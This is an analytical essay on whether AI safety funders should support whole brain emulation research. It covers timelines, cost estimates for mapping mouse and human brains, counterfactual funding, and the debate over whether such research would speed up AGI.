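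Functionalization starts with growing neurons from stem cells. AGI could run thousands of cultures side by side, but the memo's author assumes it could not make the cells mature faster. Detailed molecular simulations might replace some of the experiments, but they are currently very slow. One simulation of a single chain of chemical reactions in one tiny branch of a neuron took about ten days to simulate ten seconds, and learning involves many such chains over minutes or hours. AGI might find much faster methods, though researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

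The mouse tests are necessary because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers scanned a person and then discovered that they had failed to label an important protein, they could not scan that brain again. Other problems, such as a drifting personality, would take time to show up. The memo's author expects a human emulation to run at no more than about five times normal speed, so observing six months of its life would take more than a month, and the timetable does not include that check.

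For the human scan, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each one cubic millimetre. Each block needs four to five days of processing, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. More microscopes would shorten the imaging but not this waiting. The memo's author also doubts that a superintelligence could avoid this processing by scanning a living brain, because the best existing methods for living brains are either far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep.

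The timetable may be too optimistic about equipment. The memo estimates that a one-year scan would need 16,000 microscopes, so a scan lasting two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the rest during the earlier steps. That is possible with AGI, but a small industry would have to expand enormously within a year.

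But a delay of one to two years isn't very long. If AI capabilities rose slowly after the first AGI, or a moratorium held, emulations could still arrive in time to matter. The timing argument is strongest if AI improves very quickly once AGI exists.

### Davidad's plan for 2040

The best-known plan for achieving emulation sooner comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. In a 2023 talk he called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads, or emulations of particular people, before 2040, a date that assumes unlimited funding. He defended the plan later that year in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the LessWrong user jacobjacob, who organised it.

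The plan is to expand the brain tissue, label the proteins in its cell membranes, image it with light microscopes, and use machine learning to turn the images into equations that predict the brain's activity. Researchers would practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. An organoid can be thin enough to film while it is alive, so researchers could film its activity, then slice and scan it and check whether the scan predicts what they filmed. This would help with the faster parts of functionalization.

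In the dialogue, davidad works out how much imaging a human brain would need:

1. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanded 11 times in each direction, they would fill about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so it would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years.
3. To finish in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes.

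To finish before 2040 on this schedule, the project would have to start imaging by about 2029, with the microscopes built and the labelling method working, and nobody is close to that. But the memo's later estimate of 16,000 microscopes for one year is equivalent to 1,600 for ten years, several hundred times fewer than davidad's. It relies on pairing the fastest current microscopes with the best method of preparing tissue, a combination that researchers have yet to demonstrate at the necessary resolution.

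Davidad was more worried about the labels. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, and he thought an emulation would require data on the amounts of at least dozens of them. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this would block the project. X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan the brain much faster, but they can distinguish very few labels. They would be enough only if researchers could infer which proteins a neuron contains from its shape. Another participant thought the biggest danger was that researchers would keep adjusting their models to fit the data without ever finding out what was missing.

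The plan also leaves out slow changes in the brain. Davidad reasoned that people react too quickly for chemicals to have spread far, so the processing behind those reactions must happen in membranes and synapses. Commenters replied that much of what people care about takes longer than a quick reaction. One pointed out that worms store some of what they learn in proteins inside single neurons, which a scan of membranes and synapses could miss. Davidad answered that uploads made by any process he knew of would "probably be unable to learn or form memories".

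His 2040 date is therefore for a less capable emulation than most advocates want, and it doesn't contradict later forecasts for one that can learn. He also said he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he did not think it would save the world.

### Koene's hedge

Koene argues in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2024) that emulation is worth funding in case machine learning stalls. He does not predict that emulation will arrive first.

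He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about effective compute, which combines the computing power used for AI with improvements in algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. In the best years of Moore's law, the trend towards denser computer chips, computing power grew only 10- to 30-fold per decade.

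Much of this growth comes from gains that companies can make only once. They can raise their spending on a computing cluster to perhaps a trillion dollars, but the size of the economy then limits further increases. They can switch to chips designed only for AI and hire most of the best researchers. Aschenbrenner expected growth to become several times slower after the early 2030s. He concluded that AGI would most likely arrive this decade, but that it might be a long way off if it did not.

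Koene concentrates on the second possibility, that bigger computers will not be enough. AI developers would then need new ideas, and he thinks they may well have to get them from the brain. He favours emulation over ordinary neuroscience because it would show how different parts of the brain work together and let researchers follow a single thought through the actual circuits, rather than rely on correlations.

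He wrote in June 2024 that the answer would be apparent within a few years. So far there is no sign of a stall. AI systems have gone from answering questions to carrying out long projects, and they have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard as recently as 2025. This makes AGI more likely to arrive before growth slows, the outcome in which the hedge is worth least. It doesn't refute Koene, though, because the slowdown he describes would begin only in the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner predicted fast progress until then, whether or not AGI follows.

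A more basic objection is that Koene wants emulation research to supply ideas for building AGI, which a funder worried about AGI may not want to support. A different version of the hedge avoids this problem. If machine learning stalled for twenty years, a human emulation could arrive before AGI, and a funder might pay for some early work in case that happens.

The field's slow growth would then be a reason to start soon. The memo's author expects funding for emulation to achieve almost nothing if AGI is less than five years away, because new laboratories take years to staff and equip. If AGI is twenty years away, laboratories that open now would have time to produce something. The value of the hedge therefore depends mostly on how likely the funder thinks a long stall is, and that probability has fallen since Koene wrote.

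## What a programme would cost and how much a safety funder would add

A human brain emulation would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than safety funders have available. The early stages are much cheaper, but a funder has to consider whether governments or other donors would pay for them anyway. No large safety funder has publicly given either point as a reason for declining to fund emulation. Both points appear in the 2026 memo, along with a detailed costing.

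### From a fly to a human

The first stage would be to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. Schons puts the cost at around $100 million, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts it in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the money would pay for recording the activity of whole brains and then mapping those same brains. With enough of these paired datasets, researchers could test which biological details a model needs. Work on pairing the two kinds of data in zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading of the brain maps was still unfinished when Schons wrote.

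Schons gives these prices for the later stages:

| Project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| First mouse connectome | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions |
| First mouse emulation, in the 2030s | About $1 billion |
| First human connectome, at today's prices | About $100 billion |
| First human emulation, by the late 2040s | Tens of billions |

Schons warns that the two emulations could easily cost ten times as much. The human figures also look inconsistent, since an emulation includes a connectome and so should cost at least as much as one. He bases the $100 billion figure on today's prices for microscopes and storage, and presumably expects those prices to fall by the 2040s.

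Mapping the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, researchers would need to reduce the cost to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

### Mapping a mouse brain

Most recent estimates for the mouse start from Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report on how to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. It recommended a complete map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Proofreading was by far the most expensive step and would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

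Schons quotes the report's dollar figures. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also quotes them and adds the cost of the software that aligns the images and traces the neurons.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 microscopes for five years | $200–300 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons, over two years | $800 million |
| Proofreading, over 7 to 15 years | $7–21 billion |

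The total is about $8 billion to $22 billion, and roughly 90% of it is for proofreading. If proofreading takes 100,000 person-years, that is $70,000 to $210,000 per proofreader per year, which is a plausible wage.

The number of hours may be too low, though. It works out to about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, whereas Schons reports that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He also estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or about $70 billion for the whole brain.

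### How the price has changed since 2023

Newer methods could make each of these steps cheaper. For imaging, the main advance is LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they swelled mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. They could trace neurons about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy. LICONN is much slower than the fastest electron microscopes, but it runs on far cheaper equipment.

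The 80-fold saving from Google's PATHFINDER software would lower the 2023 estimate for proofreading from $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million. Schons also gives the software's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If he means per hour of human work, a mouse brain would still take about 3,700 person-years, or $260–780 million at the same wages. A total of $100 million for the first mouse connectome looks optimistic, and the low hundreds of millions looks more realistic.

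E11 Bio, the nonprofit Payne works for, hopes its neuron-colouring method, PRISM, will remove most of the remaining proofreading. Researchers use viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. If the software loses track of a neuron between two images, it can use the barcode to find that neuron again. Payne forecast in December 2024 that PRISM would make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper within five years. That would reduce the 2023 total to $80–220 million, and later maps might cost as little as $10 million each.

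This is a developer's forecast for its own product. When Payne made it, E11 Bio had tried PRISM on part of one brain region, the hippocampus. The 18 proteins in its demonstration allow 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse brain, although E11 Bio planned to increase the number of combinations about tenfold each year. The barcodes are also hard to get into neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that a leading virus for this reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when researchers inject it into the bloodstream.

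Payne also wrote that light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, could match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. He cites a microscope called ExA-SPIM, but the tests of it described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* fell well short of the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

The savings from PRISM may not apply to people either. The barcodes have to be in place before the brain dies, so someone who wanted to be emulated would first need viruses to carry new genes into nearly all of their 86 billion neurons. Without the barcodes, a human map would depend on better tracing software.

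### Scanning a human brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* costs the human scan in two ways. The calculation for electron microscopy goes as follows:

1. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.
2. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can average 200 million voxels a second. One of them would need about 80 years for the mouse brain.
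3. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

Nobody has done the mouse scan. The survey behind the memo's figure projects that 20 microscopes could do it in four years, but the memo describes the scan as already done.

The memo estimates that the human scan would cost roughly $100 billion. Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same again. A microscope-year therefore costs between $200,000 and $6.7 million, and the whole scan between $38 billion and $1.3 trillion. The calculation assumes the fastest machines, which cost several million dollars each, so $100 billion is probably too low.

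Expansion microscopy looks much cheaper:

1. At LICONN's speed, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year.
2. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would take about 900,000 microscope-years.
3. ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as fast as LICONN. If it could image LICONN's tissue at that speed, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years.
4. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs up to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $4 billion.

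Nobody has built the combination in the third step. ExA-SPIM's best demonstrated resolution is about 250 nanometres, compared with LICONN's 20. A new lens and greater expansion might improve ExA-SPIM's resolution to 50–150 nanometres, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. If the finished microscope ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the price would rise to $40 billion.

The memo also gives several other prices for the human scan, mostly because it counts different things:

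| Price | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| $4 billion | 16,000 microscopes at today's prices |
| $1–2 billion | The parts for 16,000 microscopes, bought in bulk |
| $1 billion | A slower scan that uses fewer microscopes for three to five years |
| $10 billion | Enough equipment to scan as fast as possible |

The memo does not explain the $1 billion, but it matches the cost of 4,000 microscopes at today's prices, each running for four years.

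None of these prices seems to include storing the images, which would cost about $2.4 billion for a year in the cloud, or $100–500 million on purpose-built hardware. Imaging would also cost more if technicians had to stain the tissue several times to show different proteins. Tavakoli and colleagues have trained software to use the unlabelled structure to predict where some of those proteins are, which could reduce the number of staining rounds.

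Proofreading is a much larger omission. In the best-known sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Even if proofreading were 80 times faster, it would take 1.9 million person-years and cost about $130 billion at $70,000 a year. AGI could do this work almost for free. Without AGI, $4 billion would pay for the images but not a usable map.

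One of the memo's appendices also contains two slips. It says a one-millimetre block of tissue would measure 16 centimetres after 16-fold expansion, instead of 16 millimetres. With the correct size, the laboratory would have to handle about 26 litres of gel at a time, not 26 cubic metres. The appendix also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a block with a thousandth of the volume. Even at the faster speed the memo assumes, imaging a full block would take about five days, which roughly doubles its time in the laboratory. Neither slip affects the estimate of 16,000 microscope-years.

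### What functionalization would cost

The cost of functionalization depends on how many measurements it would take, which is unknown. The memo estimates $30 to $100 per measurement. Including equipment, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, ten million would cost $500 million to $1 billion, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

By the memo's own figures, experiments with ten million measurements would cost at most a quarter as much as a $4 billion human scan, and experiments with 100 million would cost at most two and a half times as much. The memo nevertheless claims that the first would cost about as much as the scan and the second ten times as much.

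Replacing the experiments with molecular simulations would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, though better algorithms could greatly reduce that.

Functionalization may be mostly a one-off expense. If people differ much more in how their neurons are wired than in the rules those neurons follow, researchers could use the same rules for every emulation, but they would still have to scan each new person's brain.

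### What safety funders could afford

Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that philanthropists gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. At that rate, their combined giving would take 16 to 27 months to pay for a $1 billion mouse emulation and at least 40 years to pay for a $30 billion human emulation.

The budget of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is not much bigger. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a neurotechnology newsletter, puts the funder's spending across all causes, including global health, at about $1 billion a year, but the comparison it quotes implies about $750 million.

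More philanthropic money may become available. The same newsletter quotes an essay in which Nan Ransohoff predicts that high company valuations and stock market listings will bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year into philanthropy. AI safety would get only part of this, and emulation projects would have to compete for a share of that part.

A fly or zebrafish emulation is affordable now. If it cost $100 million over five years, that would be $20 million a year, or about 3–4% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. This would be a large commitment for one speculative project, but a funder that thought it an excellent bet could pay for it. Cost therefore explains why safety funders haven't tried to emulate a human, but it doesn't explain why they have funded so little of the early work.

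### What governments and other donors spend

The US government's BRAIN Initiative has been the largest public funder of this kind of neuroscience. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, its budget fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024, and to $321 million in 2025. Replacing the lost $359 million would have taken at least half as much money as philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

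Part of the initiative's money goes to the NIH's connectomics programme, whose first grants total about $30 million a year. Schons reports that the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a map of the whole brain by 2033.

Other countries are working on brain maps too. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award to a team in Cambridge, England, that wants to map whole vertebrate brains, eventually including a mouse's. In Asia and Australia, the SYNAPSE consortium is coordinating about ten synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, to image a whole human brain. At its target resolution of 300 nanometres, researchers could locate cells and follow long fibres but could not see individual synapses.

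Private money supports several smaller efforts. Philanthropists fund E11 Bio, and the Fieldcrest Foundation is credited with funding *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map. Bock wants to help researchers who lack suitable microscopes with smaller projects that compare tissue samples, and he doesn't plan to map another whole brain.

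Much of the public spending on connectomics would help with emulation, but little of it is intended for that purpose. A neuroscientist studying disease may want to compare small samples from many brains, whereas an emulation requires one complete brain with its molecules labelled. More public funding could therefore still leave important gaps.

### How much a grant would add

The counterfactual argument against funding emulation is that governments already spend so much on neuroscience that a safety funder's contribution would change very little. No large safety funder has publicly given this reason, but the memo relies on a version of it, in which a donor's share of the total shrinks as other funding grows.

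Open Philanthropy reached the opposite conclusion about Ed Boyden's laboratory in 2016, when it thought other funders would not pay for the work. Whether the argument holds depends on which spending the grant is compared with. A grant of $10 million a year would compare with other spending as follows:

| Comparison | Spending per year | Size of the grant relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| All neuroscience, most of it on disease | About $30 billion | 0.03% |
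| Basic neuroscience relevant to how brains compute, higher estimate | $2–4 billion | 0.25–0.5% |
| The same, lower estimate | $1–2 billion | 0.5–1% |
| "Basic neuroscience" worldwide, 20-year average | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| The BRAIN Initiative in 2025 | $321 million | 3% |
| The NIH connectomics programme's first grants | $30 million | 33% |
| Work specifically on emulation | $20–100 million | 10–50% |

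The $0.5 billion figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which gives no source for it. It can't be a current total for all basic neuroscience, because the BRAIN Initiative alone had more than that before the cuts. It may be low because it is an average that includes years with less funding, or because it counts only work close to emulation. The memo repeats the figure but notes that Claude considered $2–4 billion more reasonable. The memo's appendix on AI progress uses $2–4 billion in one place and $1–2 billion in another, for what seems to be the same kind of research.

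The memo's figures for emulation are also imprecise. It puts current spending in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, but says that $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times the annual total, which implies between $20 million and $100 million.

A small share of a large total does not by itself make a grant useless, however. What matters is whether anyone else would pay for the same work, and that varies from one project to another:

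- **Mapping a mouse brain.** The NIH and Wellcome both support work towards this, so a safety funder might only bring the map forward. The cuts to the BRAIN Initiative weaken this objection, because the public programmes may now take longer or leave more undone.
- **Emulating a fly or zebrafish.** Several groups have built parts of what this would require, but no government has announced a programme to put them together. A grant of $20 million a year could make a large difference.
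- **Learning how neurons change over hours and days.** The memo's author thinks this would be the most valuable work to fund early, and that almost nobody is doing it. A grant would duplicate very little.

A successful early project could also attract money that would not otherwise have gone to emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a working mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in a human one. A fly emulation might similarly attract investment in a mouse emulation, on a smaller scale. But public funders could respond to a private grant by moving their own money elsewhere, and the grant would then add less than its full value.

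The counterfactual argument is therefore strong against funding a general mouse map but weak against funding functionalization. The main doubt about functionalization is whether it would succeed. According to the memo, it is the least likely of the early investments to deliver, because it may require AI so capable that AGI would already be close.

### How much money the field could use

A very large grant could be hard to spend well, even where nobody else is funding the work. On the memo's figures, $1 billion would pay for a decade or more of emulation research at the current rate. Its author does not expect that money to produce a decade of progress, because new laboratories take a long time to set up. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so $1 billion would come to more than $2 million for each of them.

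There are more people to recruit than that number suggests. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that up to 5,000 people work in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Some may be looking for new funding. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found deep anxiety among neuroscientists about US funding cuts. A programme can also spend money faster on equipment than on people. Twenty of the most expensive electron microscopes would cost $200 million, though a laboratory would still have to find trained staff to run them.

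The limit on how fast the field can grow matters less if the money arrives slowly. Over ten years, $1 billion is $100 million a year. If each new researcher cost $200,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for 500 people and roughly double the field. Doubling it would be difficult in one year but manageable over several. A funder that expects AGI within five years does not have time to spend the money this slowly.

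The limit hardly affects small grants. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists projects at every level of funding:

| Budget | Examples |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | A catalogue of public datasets for each animal; benchmarks for brain models |
| $1 million or more | Filling gaps in recordings from worms, flies and fish; better proofreading software |
| $10 million or more | Recording and mapping 5 to 20 individual insects; mapping 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain |
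| $100 million or more | An insect emulation; the first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion or more | A mouse emulation |

Existing laboratories could start many of the projects in the first two rows almost immediately. The third row is well within a large safety funder's budget. Some of its projects would suit a focused research organisation, the survey's term for a non-profit that hires a team to build one tool or dataset. E11 Bio is one, and Payne wrote that it had assembled its team in two years.

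It is hard to use both the absorption limit and the counterfactual argument against the same grant, because $10 million is a lot of money in any field that cannot absorb $1 billion, while a field that already receives billions a year could easily spend another $10 million. A funder could reasonably decline to help map a mouse brain because governments are already paying for it, or to put $1 billion into functionalization because too few people could do the work, but neither reason applies to a $10 million grant for functionalization.

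## Whether brain research would speed up dangerous AI

Research towards emulation could give AI developers ideas or tools that help them build AGI sooner, or build a kind that is harder to control. A grant for emulation would then increase the risk that the funder exists to reduce. The worry applies most to functionalization, the part of the work where a grant would otherwise contribute the most.

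No large safety funder has publicly cited this spillover argument as a reason for declining an emulation project. The largest considered the argument in 2016 and went ahead with the gift.

### Open Philanthropy's answer in 2016

While Open Philanthropy was deciding on its first gift to Ed Boyden's brain-mapping laboratory, someone it did not name raised two worries with its staff. Faster mapping might leave less time for the technical research that could prevent a disaster with misaligned superintelligent AI. It might also push AI development towards designs inspired by neuroscience, whose long-term risks could be harder to manage. Open Philanthropy left out the detailed arguments because they were very complicated and had not affected its decision.

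Open Philanthropy set the worries aside for three reasons. It found the arguments highly speculative. Dario Amodei, the adviser who had recommended the laboratory, had an intuition that advances in neuroscience would have limited consequences for AI. Open Philanthropy also thought there were plausible arguments that the research would reduce the risks from AI.

Open Philanthropy discussed this possible harm only briefly and relied on the intuition of Amodei, who had also proposed the gift. Plausible arguments in both directions show only that nobody knew whether the effect would be good or bad. But Amodei's intuition has held up well so far, because AI has advanced enormously since 2016 with very little help from neuroscience. The decision concerned about $3 million to make brain maps cheaper, and Open Philanthropy did not present it as a policy on larger projects or on emulation.

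### Earlier versions of the argument

People who worried about AI were at first mostly favourable to emulation. The vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop believed that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer (Salamon, 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*).

But speeding up emulation could be a bad idea even if emulation is the safer technology. In a LessWrong debate from around 2010, one user proposed working on emulation as a safer route than designing a friendly AI from scratch. A commenter replied that researchers at two of the main organisations studying AI risk agreed it would probably be better for emulation to come first, but the commenter was much less sure that speeding it up was the best use of extra effort. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make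 powerful AI possible well before emulation. In that case, faster scanning would mainly bring AI sooner and make it more brain-like.

Others thought researchers could avoid speeding up dangerous AI. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. The commenter guessed that emulation had more research topics that would contribute little to brain-like AI, but admitted knowing little about the field.

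The question became practical in May 2014, when OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, was raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In *OpenWorm and differential technological development* (2014), a LessWrong user who had pledged $250 asked whether to give significantly more. Differential technological development means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. The economist Robin Hanson had divided the requirements for emulation into computing power, brain scanning and models of cells, and the user took his argument to favour faster progress on cell models. One commenter argued in support that the sooner cell simulation works, the weaker the computers it will have to run on, so any change in society will be gradual.

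The user then had second thoughts, because brain-like AI might be harder to make provably safe than AI with a more mathematical design. OpenWorm's coordinator replied that better cell models would also help medicine. He added that OpenWorm published its results, whereas a private developer might keep similar work secret and gain too much power from it. Publishing prevents one company from monopolising the technology, but it also makes spillover more likely because every AI developer can read the results.

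Another commenter in *OpenWorm and differential technological development* was nervous that emulation research would accelerate other kinds of AI through "spillover technology" and by making people more interested in the subject. The commenter was unsure whether the research was good or bad overall, and preferred to give elsewhere because many other causes had benefits that clearly outweighed their risks. A safety funder today could decline emulation on the same grounds without deciding that it was harmful.

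OpenWorm raised $121,000. More than twelve years later, the leading AI systems owe nothing obvious to attempts to simulate the worm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adapts his main points in its profile *Whole brain emulation*. Researchers who build emulations by scanning and simulating brains will probably be limited mainly by scanners and computers, and may not need to understand much neuroscience. But they could still learn enough from the data they collect to build brain-like AI, which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds. Even after emulation succeeds, people might still build other forms of AI if those could be more intelligent than emulations. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

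80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Many safety funders would accept the first condition, but the second looks very unlikely given current forecasts.

### The argument step by step

The forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful makes the fullest version of the case. Its argument has three premises:

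1. Researchers will make partial emulations, or learn how to make them, well before they can make a whole one.
2. Some of those partial emulations will contain algorithms that make the human brain powerful.
3. AI developers will use those algorithms to build AGI sooner.

Partial emulations will almost certainly come first, because some parts of an emulation are much easier to get than others. If full emulation came first instead, according to the essay, a project would have no brain data for the first 95% of the research and then suddenly have all of it. The field has not worked that way, since researchers already have maps and simple models of small brains.

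Partial emulations are less certain to help anyone build AGI. The essay defines the term broadly enough to include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, along with the tools and knowledge for making one. A simulated neuron might be of no use to an AI company. But the author argues that a human emulation has to be as capable as a person, so a project close to finishing one would already have captured much of what makes people capable.

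A commenter objected that having the data is not the same as understanding it. AI researchers can already read every number inside a large language model, and this has not given them a theory of intelligence. But developers might not need a theory, because they could take a working piece of an emulated brain, make it larger, and train it to do whatever they wanted.

Some developers are already looking for such algorithms. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the "core algorithm" of the brain. This supports the third premise, but it also weakens the case against a safety funder supporting emulation, because an emulation project adds little danger if a well-funded company finds the algorithm anyway. The essay accepts that such a project might then be worth trying.

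According to the essay, solving almost all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a programme has an 80% chance of getting almost nowhere, a 19% chance of stalling in that harmful range, and a 1% chance of finishing. It is then 19 times as likely to do harm as to succeed, so it would be worth funding only if the benefit of success were more than 19 times as large as the harm.

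Researchers could make the problem worse by using machine learning to fill in whatever they cannot measure. The 2025 survey of the field proposes to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and to apply the result to larger brains. The essay's author fears that researchers would go further and train parts of the model to perform well. Finding a learning rule that works is much easier than finding the one that human neurons use. The resulting program might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else, but still be useful to AI developers.

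The author admits that they are far from an expert in neuroscience, formed most of these opinions recently, and have spent little time looking for a plan that avoids the problem.

### Ways to avoid the spillover

One possible plan is to keep the work secret until the emulation is finished. The essay's author doubts that a project of this size could stay secret for the years it would take. People change jobs, and knowing that a method works makes it easier to reproduce.

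Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding it. With a perfect scanner, they could in principle record every atom and simulate the result, but in practice they have to save effort by building simplified models of neurons and testing them on small pieces of brain. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

A third approach, which davidad's plan takes, is to leave out the slow changes that let a brain learn. This would keep the most dangerous algorithms out of developers' hands. But the essay's author thinks a human who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which already exists. When a commenter suggested combining many short-lived copies into a larger system, the author asked whether 30-second humans could save the world in five years. A good reason to think so might have changed the author's mind about emulation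 based mainly on connectomics.

Another commenter wanted to start with flies and mice before moving on to small primates, and was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence. The author worried that someone else could scale up the emulated mouse cortex and train it, rather than about the mouse itself. This concern would apply even more strongly to a monkey.

The commenter replied that AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable, so a leak from brain research would hardly matter. The author answered that this also undermines the case for emulation. An emulated person could protect humanity from AI only by doing something the companies' systems could not yet do. To build that person, researchers would first have to put the missing ability into a computer, where AI developers might obtain it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants emulations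 to outperform AI, but a weaker one to someone who wants an emulation mainly because it would have human values.

### Byrnes's distinction between the cortex and the drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agreed with much of the essay. He would guess that an emulation research project was harmful if he knew no details about it, though he held this view weakly. But he objected to treating so much research as one category. He thought a funder should ask what each project would teach people and what they could do with that knowledge. He had already asked this about brain mapping, and answered favorably, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023).

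Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. If researchers understood it well enough to run something similar on a computer, AI developers could use it to build AGI. Another part of the brain, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the core logic of innate human drives. It is a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, many with a peculiar job such as keeping track of loneliness. He wants to map these groups because researchers might learn from them how to give an AI good motives.

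Byrnes draws a parallel with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Developers need a good learning algorithm to build AGI, so someone will find one before AGI arrives, whoever pays for the research. They hardly need to understand the reward function, which defines what the system is trying to achieve, and most people in the field ignore it. Progress on reward functions might therefore never happen unless someone deliberately works on them. Byrnes criticises safety researchers who publish an idea because alignment requires it, without noticing that AGI requires it too. Someone else would have published the idea before AGI anyway, so these researchers only make it available sooner.

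A map of the whole brain would cover the cortex as well as the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes gives several reasons to think it would reveal little about how the cortex learns:

- The cortex repeats similar circuits, so neuroscientists can study them in small samples. Thousands of studies have already done this, and there are atlases of the genes active in every type of cell in the mouse cortex.
- A map made at one moment might show what an animal knows, but the danger lies in how a brain works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.
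- Copying a brain without understanding it would be hopelessly slow. By his account, the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate every transistor in the original machine.

The first reason is strong only if the cortex is uniform, which is still a hypothesis. The essay's author pointed out that human cortex might differ from mouse cortex in ways that give AI developers new ideas. The comparison with *Pong* is also open to doubt, because a neuron model can leave out most of the underlying chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a large cluster of AI chips could run a human emulation in real time.

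The essay's author was more sceptical about the benefits. Research on drives might be safe because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, but it might fail for the same reason. Researchers may not be able to understand a very intelligent mind's values without knowing what happens to them when the mind examines and changes itself. Byrnes thought this standard was too high, since nobody asks to understand the next generation of humans that well before handing them the world. The author replied that future humans will share our values because they are human, but an artificial mind has no such starting point.

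They also differed on how much a delay is worth. The author thought AGI was more likely than not to be over 20 years away and, as a rough illustration, would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, and saw no realistic way to stop research towards it everywhere. He thought that if AGI is coming anyway, safety researchers should accept a small risk of speeding it up for a better chance of making it safe.

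The author and Byrnes held fairly similar views on mapping itself. The author had a little sympathy for the view that connectomics could be helpful if it did not try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. Byrnes conceded that even his ideal project had some chance of making AGI arrive sooner.

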